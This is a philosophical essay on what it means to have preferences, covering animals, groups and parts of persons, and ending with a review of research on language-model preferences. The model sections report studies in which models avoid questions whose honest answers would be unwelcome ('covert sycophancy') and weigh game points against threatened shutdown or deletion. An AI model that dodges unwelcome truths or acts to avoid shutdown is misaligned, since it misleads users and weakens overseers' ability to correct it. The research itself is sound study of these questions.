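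The need for a choice doesn't make the answers arbitrary. Physicists have to choose a frame of reference before they can say how fast a train is going, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed, and some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame. It would help to know which facts about agents are also independent of the choice. Replying to comments on *Discovering Agents*, one author said he expected the method to still find some agent in a system after variables were merged into coarser ones. He didn't expect the number of agents, or which variables count as decisions and goals, to stay the same. He had no results on this yet. If he is right, the bearer question may have a firmer answer than the content question. Observers with different diagrams could agree that the house contains an agent, but not on how many it contains or what they want.

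## Which entities have preferences?

Few people doubt that the woman with the thermostat has preferences. People disagree about much simpler things, such as rocks and thermostats, and about animals with brains very different from hers, the groups she belongs to, and the parts she is made of.

### Rocks and thermostats

In an online debate about whether powerful agents must maximise expected utility, one participant gave a rock as a limiting case, arguing that a theorem about consistent preferences doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. His opponent replied that one can equally well describe the rock as indifferent between all options, which gives it a complete ordering and a constant utility function.

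An empty ordering and a constant utility function are different mathematical objects, since the first compares no options and the second ranks them all as equal. Adding 100 euros to one of two options can show whether a person ranks them as equal or doesn't rank them at all, because someone who ranked them as equal would then prefer the one with the money. This test doesn't work on the rock, which doesn't prefer 100 euros to nothing.

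On either description, the rock doesn't prefer any outcome to another. Someone who wants to help the rock also doesn't need to choose between the descriptions, since a constant utility function assigns every outcome the same value. The rock has a preference only if we give it a utility function that rewards lying still, and that function doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from gravity and friction.

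The thermostat is a harder case because it responds to the temperature. Biehl and Virgo's conditions allow us to interpret it as wanting warm rooms or as hating them. If every interpretation that fits were true, the thermostat would prefer warm rooms to cold ones and also cold rooms to warm ones. So fit can't be enough, and something must make one interpretation better than the others. The thermostat mostly fails the tests for this, because a rule about a switch predicts its behavior as well as a preference does, and it doesn't adapt when its heater is rewired.

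Computer scientists often attribute preferences more readily. In the *Agents* section of their artificial intelligence textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth call anything that acts in an environment an agent, including the wind and a lamp. Purposive agents have preferences, but Poole and Mackworth treat whether something is purposive as a modelling assumption, so a dog may be purposive in one application and not in another. They also write that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping people at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably doesn't know this.

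That preference seems to belong to the designer or the owner, since the thermostat will also keep an empty room at 20 degrees. The textbook is right, though, about how people build models. A road planner can treat dogs as moving obstacles, while a dog trainer has to consider their preferences. But leaving the dog's preferences out of a model doesn't mean it has none, since it turns away from the biscuits whichever model the planner uses.

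### What a mink will pay

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used a method from consumer economics to find out what caged mink want. According to their draft, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, eight male and eight female mink each lived in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment gave access to a pool of water 20 cm deep. Five others held, respectively, a raised platform, novel objects such as traffic cones, a hay nest, toys, and a tunnel. The last was empty. The researchers put weights on the entrance doors and changed them every seven days, so that a visit took more effort in some weeks than in others.

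The pool was the most popular. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay, their second choice. According to a European Food Safety Authority review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), the heaviest door they would push averaged 2,000 g for the pool, 2,062 g for food and 1,281 g for toys. The review mentions doors of up to 3,000 g, but the draft mentions doors of only up to 1,250 g, so these averages can't come from the test exactly as the draft describes it.

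If preferences are choices, these figures are the mink's preferences. But other choices give a different ranking. In one study that the review covers, young female mink with free access to water swam for only about two minutes a day, and young males for less than one, so by that measure swimming hardly matters to them. The mink with weighted doors also made fewer but longer visits as the doors got heavier, so counting visits understates how much they valued the pool. When Hansen and Jensen gave mink two minutes with the reward each time they earned it, the mink worked as hard for a running wheel as for water. An observer faces the same difficulty with people who choose one bet but put a higher price on another, and has to decide which behaviour to count as the preference.

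Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, also fixed the amount an animal received each time it completed the required task. Their twelve mice lived together next to a test cage that they could enter one at a time. In one corner, a mouse could drink plain water for ten seconds after poking a sensor with its nose, and the number of pokes required rose by one a day. In another, a single poke always gave access to water containing bitter quinine. After 64 days, ten of the twelve mice were still making all the pokes required for plain water, and the researchers stopped the test. By behavioural standards, that is a very strong preference. Such tests can mislead, however. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that animals in bare cages may find pressing a lever rewarding in itself.

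If preferences are mental states, researchers need evidence of the states that produce the choices. Mason and colleagues shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. It rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but it didn't rise without the hay or the empty compartment. This suggests that some internal state of the mink depends on access to the pool even when they have no choice to make. But cortisol also helps to fuel activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also tended to become more active, so the rise may partly reflect extra movement rather than frustration.

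Mason and colleagues also concluded that the mink responded to losing the pool much as they did to losing food. This is doubtful, because their draft reports a t-value of 2.47 for the difference as non-significant, but a few lines later gives p = 0.03 for a t-value of 2.45. Either the first figure is a misprint or the two responses differed significantly.

### Hot sugar

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues tested whether bees will put up with harmful heat for better food. Each of 41 bees could drink from two pairs of colour-coded feeders. The first pair contained a 40% sugar solution, and the second contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. After a round at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

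When all four feeders contained 40% sugar, heating two of them reduced their share of the bees' feeding from 50% to 30%. The bees avoided the heat less when the unheated feeders contained less sugar. The evidence for this trade-off isn't overwhelming (p = 0.039, from 32 bees), and every bee had the unheated round first, so a replication would be useful. Other animals make similar trade-offs. For example, it takes a stronger electric shock to make hermit crabs leave a type of shell they like.

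On a choice account, the bees have preferences between combinations, such as hot and sweet versus cool and less sweet. They are more like the woman weighing warmth against money than like a thermostat, which responds to a single reading. A bee with a fixed reflex would avoid heat equally whatever else was on offer.

The bees also seem to have something like beliefs. They landed on feeders without drinking an average of 2.45 times on the first trip and 1.09 times on the last, which suggests that they had learned to go by colour or position instead of testing each feeder. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the trade-off happens in the brain. A memory that pink feeders are hot and sweet could play the role of a belief, and weighing heat against sugar could play the role of a preference. Playing such a role is most of what Dietrich and List require of a mental state.

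Gibbons and colleagues call their result consistent with the heat causing pain, but not proof of it. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a sceptical reading of some other bumblebee experiments, in which an unexpected drop of sugar made bees readier to try ambiguous options. Greater motivation to feed would explain this without any emotion. Motivation could also explain the bees' behaviour at the hot feeders. But on a functional account, bees whose motivation to feed competes with a motivation to avoid heat already have a preference, even if they feel nothing.

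The evidence about feelings in rats is somewhat more direct. Experimenters have trained rats to distinguish an anxiety-inducing drug from salt water, and rats treat various causes of anxiety, including predators and restraint, as alike. So they seem to detect the anxiety itself, but they might do so without being conscious of it, as people with blindsight can respond to things they don't consciously see.

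### Three workers and a pay rise

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes three workers who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
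|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the proposal itself, they reject it unanimously. But if a chairperson takes a vote on each consideration and derives the decision from the results, the company buys the protection. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it can't guarantee both. Voting only on proposals doesn't avoid the problem for long. A company that decides in January that the danger is serious and in March that the protection works may find in June that these decisions commit it to something its members now oppose.

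The philosophers Christian List and Pettit proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a group votes on logically connected questions. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for any consistent views that the members may have.
2. It always gives the group complete and consistent views.
3. It gives every member's views equal weight.
4. It decides each question only by the members' views on that question, and in the same way for each.

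List and Pettit think that groups should usually give up the last condition. In the example, the company would then choose the protection over the pay rise although all three owners prefer the pay rise. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can have attitudes of its own. Two groups whose members have the same views can even reach opposite decisions because they use different procedures. List and Pettit rely on functionalism and Dennett's intentional stance, so to have attitudes the company only has to form views, keep them consistent and act on them. They do not suppose that it is conscious.

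List has written that this view of groups is now fairly widely accepted. The political philosopher Lars Moen argues that we explain groups better by looking only at their members, because members vote strategically. Suppose A sees that the company is about to buy protection she thinks won't work. If she pretends to think the danger is slight, she keeps her pay rise, because the company officially decides that there is no serious danger, although two of its three owners think there is. This decision would baffle someone who treated the company as a rational agent forming beliefs from evidence, but it makes sense to anyone who knows what A wants. List and Pettit suggest ways to get members to vote sincerely, but Moen doubts these would work.

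Another objection is that the workers may want to keep their agreement to abide by the vote. If a preference takes in everything a person considers relevant, as Hausman holds, then each worker prefers buying the protection once the vote has favored it, just as the man who promised to visit his aunt prefers to visit her. The company then has no preference that its members lack. But this objection uses the company's decision to explain its members' preferences, and someone who wants to explain groups by their members needs the explanation to run the other way.

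Strategic voting also doesn't show that groups never have attitudes. If the company later turns down accident insurance because of its official view of the danger, that view predicts its behaviour better than its owners' private opinions do. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses a court's past decisions to test how often this happens. Sometimes a court's stated reasoning includes a premise that only a minority of its judges supported. If such premises carried as much weight in later cases as the reasoning that a majority supported, this would suggest that the court's attitudes differ from those of its members. The study found no such difference.

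This is evidence against List and Pettit, but it comes from only one kind of group. Courts often publish individual judges' views, which makes it unusually easy to consider the judges separately from the court. The dispute continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which contrasts group agency with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

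### When parts of a person disagree

If both a company and its owners can have preferences, perhaps parts of a person can too. Suppose that on a cold morning a woman thinks she should get up and go to work, but hates the idea of leaving her bed. One explanation is that her attitudes are about different things, since her job can be good for her even if the next ten minutes are unpleasant. Another is that she is a single person with inconsistent attitudes. A third is that the judgement and the aversion come from separate systems, which disagree as two people might.

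The last explanation attributes preferences to the parts, but few parts would pass the tests that the thermostat fails. The reflex that pulls her hand away from a hot pan would fail them, because a simple rule describes it. Her aversion to getting up seems more promising, because it can lead her to reset the alarm, pretend to have a cold or offer to work from home. But all of these rely on her knowledge of clocks, illness and her employer. A part that can pursue its aim in so many ways has to draw on most of her mind, so it is unclear why we should call it a part.

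Suppose two parts of a person qualify as having preferences, and one prefers bed while the other prefers work. It doesn't follow that the person herself prefers either. On a choice account, her preference is whatever she chooses. On Hausman's account, it is her total ranking, to which both parts contribute. Armstrong would combine the parts' judgements using weights that her meta-preferences can change.

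On an interpretationist account, whether a preference belongs to a person or only to a part of her depends on the pattern in her behaviour. Suppose she pays for a taxi so that she can stay in bed a little longer and still arrive on time. It makes most sense to attribute that preference to her as a whole, because a part that wanted only to sleep would not have paid for the taxi, and neither would a part that wanted only to be on time. If she instead puts the alarm clock out of reach every evening and unplugs it every morning, an observer might predict her behaviour better by supposing that there are two agents with opposed aims. There may then be no answer to what she prefers, as with a deadlocked committee.

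### Is the boundary sharp?

| | What it would choose | A state with a motivating role | The best interpretation | An inner representation | Felt attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Only if switching is choosing | No, unless a sensor reading is a belief | No | No | No |
| Mink | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Bumblebee | Yes | Probably | Probably | Perhaps | Unknown |
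| Company | Yes | Yes, for List and Pettit | Disputed | Only if its records count | No |
| Part of a person | Only if it can act alone | Perhaps | Only if it predicts better than the person does | Perhaps | Unclear whose feeling it is |

Some of the uncertainty in the table is about the facts. There may be a definite answer to whether a bumblebee feels anything, even if nobody knows it. Similarly, when Orseau and colleagues call a moving triangle probably a device, they mean that it is likely to be a device, not that it is mostly one.

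Other entries would remain uncertain even if we knew everything about the case. On the intentional stance, a mental description can work slightly or much better than a mechanical one, so having preferences is a matter of degree. The bees fall between the thermostat and the woman, and learning more about them wouldn't necessarily move them to either end. Whether a state combines with beliefs to produce action may also be a matter of degree, so the view that preferences are inner representations may not give the sharper boundary its supporters could hope for. For example, a memory that can combine with only one desire is much less like a belief than one that can combine with hundreds.

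Where to draw a graded boundary is partly a matter of convention. Poole and Mackworth can decide when to call a dog purposive, just as geographers can decide how high a hill must be to count as a mountain. But how much better one predicts the dog by supposing that it wants chicken doesn't depend on that decision, just as Everest's height doesn't depend on the definition of a mountain.

Which entities count as having preferences matters little for predicting behaviour, since an engineer can describe a thermostat with or without preferences, whichever is easier. It matters more to someone who wants to satisfy preferences and has to decide whose to include.

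### Whose preferences count morally?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a dilemma for people who want to help others impartially. They can give others what the helpers think is good for them, or what the recipients would want after careful reflection.

The first option involves imposing one's own will. Suppose a helper can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none, and both of them prefer the second. A helper who thinks that only pleasure is good for people would give them five each because the total is higher, and would be the only one of the three who wanted that outcome. Carlsmith would rather someone raised the chance of a future utopia by 5%, even if he never saw it, than sent him on a luxury cruise.

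Carlsmith illustrates a problem with the second option by imagining Clippy, an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. If enough Clippies live in distant star systems, satisfying the most preferences could mean building paperclip factories instead of saving lives, even though no Clippy would ever find out. The same reasoning could favour torturing someone in a desert to satisfy the preferences of enough distant sadists. The dilemma is worst for people who think that no values are objectively correct, because they can't say that their own idea of a good life is correct and Clippy's is mistaken.

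Carlsmith reluctantly chooses the first option, though he goes a long way towards giving others what they ask for. He also notices that his sympathy depends on which Clippy he imagines. He would gladly make a few paperclips for one that lies awake at night hoping for more of them, but he feels much less for an unconscious factory that turns everything it owns into paperclips. If preferences matter because they are preferences, though, it is hard to see why consciousness should make a difference. And if attributing preferences to something is only a convenient way of predicting it, then viruses, thermostats and forest fires may have them too, and it is hard to believe that every preference deserves weight.

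One response, drawing on Heathwood's distinction between dispositions and attractions, is that only felt desires matter morally. On this view, the unconscious factory may well prefer paperclips, but nobody has any reason to make them for its sake. The view doesn't remove the dilemma, because the sleepless Clippy and the sadists feel their desires strongly. It also gives little weight to someone committed to a duty that doesn't attract her. Carlsmith worries that adding a consciousness requirement is arbitrary, but he also considers a reason for it: a preference may matter only if there is someone whose point of view we can take.

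The company is another reason to separate having preferences from having preferences that count. If all entities with preferences counted equally, the company's preference for protection would weigh against its owners' preferences for a pay rise, and the same three people could gain ten more votes by forming ten more committees. One can accept List and Pettit's argument that the company has preferences and still give those preferences no weight beyond the interests of the people they affect.

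One can't dismiss the bumblebees this way, because they may have feelings of their own. Gibbons and colleagues recommend taking the possibility of insect pain seriously in laboratories and conservation without waiting for proof. A researcher can follow this advice without deciding whether a bee's choice between hot and cool feeders is a preference.

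## Do language models have preferences?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Developers then usually train it to act as a helpful assistant. Unlike a bumblebee, it can answer when asked what it prefers. But it would produce a fluent answer whether or not it had preferences, so researchers have looked for patterns across many choices. Some conclude that models have strong and stable preferences, and others that most models have hardly any. They disagree about both the data and what to count as a preference.

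### Choices between descriptions

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes from a list that included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asked which outcome they preferred. The researchers then checked whether a single utility function could account for each model's answers. By this standard, a model has preferences to the extent that its stated choices are consistent with one another. More capable models made more consistent choices.

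A coherent ranking shows that a model isn't answering at random, but it doesn't show that the ranking reflects the model's own preferences. Suppose a well-read woman predicted how a typical aid worker would rank a hundred outcomes. Her answers would also fit one utility function, and the fit would probably improve as she learned more about aid workers. We should therefore expect coherence to rise with capability whether models develop their own values or only get better at imitating someone who has values.

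Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, set a stricter standard. They expect a system that cares about its own welfare to make trade-offs, giving up a little of one thing to avoid enough of another. They asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play a game in which the player picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points and tries to get as many as possible. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10. The penalties were less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time and there was no penalty. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

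This gave 48 combinations of a model and a category. A combination counted as coherent only if the model's choices changed substantially as the stakes rose, and always in the same direction. Only 5 (10.4%) met this standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gradually stopped picking 3 as the threatened restrictions on its capabilities grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking 3 until the risk of deletion reached about 50%, and then stopped. In another 17 combinations the choices changed weakly or erratically, and 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable trade-off.

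The 10.4% figure is probably too low. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, but the shift counted as a weak trade-off because it wasn't perfectly steady. With only 50 answers at each level, one or two stray answers can break a steady trend.

The 54.2% also needs careful reading, because a model that makes no trade-offs may still have a preference. In four of the six categories, Claude Opus 4.1 never varied its answers. The prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points, and Mikaelson and colleagues report that the Claude models strongly resisted giving up the option with the most points. A model that always does what the prompt asks has a consistent ordering, with obedience at the top. Similarly, a woman who wouldn't sell her wedding ring at any price makes no trade-offs, but she clearly cares about the ring.

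### Choosing a task and then doing it

The models in the earlier experiments were never going to be deleted for picking 3 or given a kayak, so their choices had no real consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and required them to carry out the tasks they chose, so that the choices would have consequences. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which is close to Thoma's view, and they take no position on whether models feel anything.

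In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and a version with twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or putting words in alphabetical order. Others were creative, such as writing metaphors or inventing joke meanings for acronyms. Even when the two kinds of task called for the same length of output, most models chose the short version more often for the tedious ones. A preference for writing less would not by itself explain this difference.

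This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with an index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories, and 20 that the researchers called "leisure" questions. To create these, they let models write essays on any topic, then used a language model to devise questions that such essays might answer. The 400 essays were very similar. A model classified 84% of them as "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention.

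Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements low. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically more than 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A 600-point gap means the more popular category is chosen about 97% of the time when the two are compared.

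Leisure questions are designed to have answers that resemble what models are most likely to write when nothing constrains them, which may be why models pick them so often. This explanation wouldn't make the preference unreal on Wang and colleagues' definition, since explaining a disposition doesn't remove it. But it would make "leisure" a misleading name if the word suggests rest or enjoyment.

The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model choosing between the two would pick the unwelcome one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids telling people what they don't want to hear by choosing to answer someone else.

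In the last experiment, the models chose between realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. They favoured professional, scientific and technical services, and favoured real estate least. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

Different models often had similar preferences. For a typical pair of models, the correlation between their rankings was 0.79 for question categories and 0.53 for industries, where 1 would mean the same order. Similar training could produce this agreement, so it isn't strong evidence that the models developed the same preferences independently.

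Wang and colleagues describe many of the preferences as emergent, because developers had no obvious reason to train models to have them. A dislike of tedious work is one example, since customers want AI systems to do such work. Models may have picked up this dislike from their training text, in which people often complain about tedious work. Versions of the models trained only to predict text would help to test this explanation, but the researchers had no access to them.

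### Preferring whichever option comes first

Many models also favoured an option because of its position. When two work assignments were otherwise equally attractive, the odds were 257 to 1 that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first and about 40 to 1 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would choose the second. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and removed the effect of position from their rankings, so these biases don't explain why real estate came last. They do affect the claim that more capable models have more coherent preferences, because the researchers counted circular preferences in the raw choices.

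For the Quora questions, circular preferences were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that had strong position biases. For the work assignments, though, the trend nearly disappeared without the seven most biased models (−0.25, p = 0.42). Wang and colleagues think the figures for all 20 models are more representative, because a set of choices counts as incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model's choices fit a utility function over tasks. But a model that nearly always takes the first option hardly ranks the tasks at all, so including it does little to show whether capable models rank them more consistently.

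One could make such a model consistent by treating "real estate, listed first" and "real estate, listed second" as different options. But as with the traveller between Boston, Alaska and California, this would remove the inconsistency only by definition.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's choices depend on how researchers elicit them, whether the model reasons first, and which character it is playing, as well as on the order of the options. Human choices also vary with wording, as in the disease problem, but order effects as large as 257-fold are rare in people.

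According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic also describes revealed preferences for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These results cover only Claude models and five features of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, urgency and how much agency it involves. Wang and colleagues studied 20 models, of which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on their capability index. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the trends extend to them.

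### Working for a preferred outcome

Mink chose the pool and pushed heavy doors to get to it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models would similarly work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Earlier studies of models' stated choices had found rankings that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

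They first had seven models choose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. One outcome was saving 60 giant pandas. The researchers estimated a utility function for each model in each area and tested it on choices they had set aside. The functions predicted 94.4% of those choices on average, so by Mazeika and colleagues' standard these models have very clear preferences.

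The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models picked the better entry without knowing which outcome each entry was for.

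For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman tried other changes to the prompt. In one, they stressed how important the competition was and how well the model had to perform. In another, they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled".

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging or no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
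| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the models reliably improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of writing, while the prospect of a preferred outcome did so in none. The improvement from urging shows that the judges could detect better work. A bigger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than having nothing at stake. The result was similar when the models could reason before writing their essays.

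Wang and colleagues' finding of strong preferences is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that preferences made no difference, because they tested different things. Wang and colleagues tested how a model chooses, by seeing which of two tasks it would do, while Zhou and Ackerman tested what motivates a model, by seeing whether the prospect of an outcome would improve its work on something else. Similarly, a person may always choose a window seat when one is available but not walk faster to get one.

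Wang and colleagues offered tasks for the model itself to do, while Zhou and Ackerman mostly offered benefits to people or animals elsewhere. Neither study tested whether a model would write a better essay to earn a leisure question, which would be closer to the mink experiment.

### What the missing effort implies

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods aren't finding "desires" of the kind that motivate animals, and therefore that preferences that look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. Their result has at least two other explanations.

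One explanation is that the models didn't believe the promise. A model has a reason to write a better essay only if it thinks the sponsor is real and the essay's quality will decide the competition. The harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so the models clearly took some account of the stated consequences. But the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to resist, and a model could have learned to react to such words without believing that any harm would follow.

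The other explanation is that the models work equally hard for everyone, just as a surgeon may care more about one patient than another and still operate equally well on both. But the models do better when told how much a task matters, which counts against this explanation because it suggests they weren't already doing their best.

The implications of the missing effort also depend on the account of preference. If to prefer something is to be disposed to choose it, the models have preferences even if they won't put effort into satisfying them. On Dietrich and List's account, a preference has to motivate action. Something in the models does lead them to pick metaphors over Roman numerals, but if it affects only such choices, its range is little wider than that of a thermostat setting that can only switch on a boiler. The range may be somewhat wider, since Zhou and Ackerman mention a study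 by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences also showed up in their donation advice and their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

An interpretationist would ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to a model predicts what it does. The evidence is fairly good for beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave coherently enough for descriptions of their beliefs to predict their behaviour well, though it leaves open whether these are really beliefs. The evidence is patchier for desires. Assuming that a model wants to avoid dull work would often correctly predict which task it chooses, but assuming that it wants to save the pandas would lead to wrong predictions about its essays.

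### The network or the character it plays

Even if these results show preferences, it isn't obvious whose they are, because one network can play many characters. A chatbot plays a helpful assistant by default, but it often chooses differently if a user tells it to be evil or to contradict everything. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside the network when its character, or persona, changes.

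They first had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, and calculated a utility for each task. Then they looked for a pattern in the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a task, that would predict these utilities by the formula

predicted utility = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They call w the preference vector. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

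A pattern can predict choices without causing them. To test this, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At full strength, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues had for the map they reconstructed.

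Scores on the vector also changed with the character. When Gemma played the assistant, harmless tasks scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones, but when it played an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.2 points higher. When Gilg and colleagues ran the same test with a separate model that only encoded the text of the conversations, the order didn't reverse. The network seems to represent a task as good or bad for whichever character it is playing.

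Applying the assistant's vector to other characters gives more evidence. The evil character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), so a vector that recorded only the assistant's tastes should have predicted the evil character's choices slightly worse than chance. Instead, its predictions correlated with the evil character's utilities at +0.24, which is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but has the right sign. The effect was much larger in the test on choices. Across six characters, the assistant's vector could shift the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%.

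One could say that the network has conditional preferences, like someone in Armstrong's example who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. The network would then prefer harmless tasks when playing an assistant and harmful ones when playing a villain. Such a preference is consistent, but it gives little evidence of what the network itself wants.

Some researchers suspect that a single agent is behind all the characters a language model plays, like an actor who wants good reviews whatever his character, Iago, wants. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference that all the characters shared and found no clear sign of one. This is only modest evidence against such an agent, since they studied two models and choices between everyday and harmful tasks. Those choices might not reveal the agent's own preferences, just as Iago's choice of whom to betray wouldn't reveal that the actor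 wants good reviews.

The other possibility is that the preferences belong to the character. This would explain why they are fairly stable while the assistant is speaking and why one sentence in a prompt can reverse them. It would also mean that the earlier studies describe characters. Wang and colleagues' finding that 20 models dislike tedious work, for example, would be about the characters those models play by default, which may resemble one another because their developers wanted similar assistants.

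The evidence best fits a mixture of the two, in which several characters share the network's mechanism for ranking options, but the ranking itself depends largely on the character. On a representational account, the mechanism matters most because it contains the states that cause the choices. An interpretationist would look for the most predictable pattern of behaviour, and so would usually attribute the preferences to the character.

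### Language agents and a Valentine's Day party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model alone has desires stable enough to make it an agent. They make a stronger case for language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for planning. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file in ordinary English that records its background, goals and observations. The language model selects important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise when something unexpected happens.

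One resident's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party and added their suggestions to the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most leading accounts of desire, this resident wanted to hold a party. If desires are dispositions, it had the desire because it was disposed to act in ways that would bring about a party if its recorded beliefs were true. Accounts that attribute desires by finding the best interpretation of behavior also support this conclusion, because little except the party connects all those conversations. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's version of this interpretive test makes agency depend on the observer. He asks instead for good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent, and the party arguably provides one.

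The resident fits Fodor's account equally well. The sentence about the party has content that events can satisfy or fail to satisfy, and it affects what the resident does. Unlike a thermostat's setting, it also combines with the resident's other sentences roughly as desires combine with beliefs.

Someone could object that desires are whatever plays the role that scientists discover desires play in human brains, and that a text file is unlikely to play exactly that role. But by that standard, an octopus might not have desires either.

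People who think that desire requires pleasure have a different objection. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply partly that nobody knows whether language agents are conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when many parts of a system have access to it, and a Smallville resident's memory may meet this condition. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory rather than to believe that the resident is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a better reply, which is that most accounts of desire don't mention consciousness.

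A more practical objection is that language models may be too erratic to have preferences. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) holds that a system is an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in many environments. He points out that language models may instead react to irrelevant features of a prompt. If the resident would have dropped the party because its plans appeared in a different order, the goal explains less than it seemed to. The position biases that Wang and colleagues found show that this is a real risk. They also suggest that the risk may shrink, because the average bias on work assignments was about 100 Elo points in models that could reason before answering and about 420 in the others.

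Critics also say that language models only imitate people who want things. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that two ways of debunking claims that these models have minds are not decisive, because both tend to assume what they are supposed to prove. Imitation also doesn't rule out wanting, since a child may start drinking tea to be like her parents and end up wanting it.

Fictional characters are a harder case. A novelist might give her characters detailed beliefs and desires, work out what they would do at each step, and write it down. These characters seem to meet the same conditions as the residents of Smallville, but few people think a character in a novel wants anything.

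Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond with the example of a marionette. However lifelike its movements are, explaining each one requires mentioning the puppeteer's thoughts about it. They suggest that something has desires of its own only if we can explain what it does without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about what it does. This excludes the novelist's characters. They accept that it also excludes companies, contrary to List and Pettit, because a company can sue a rival only if some lawyer thinks about filing the suit on its behalf.

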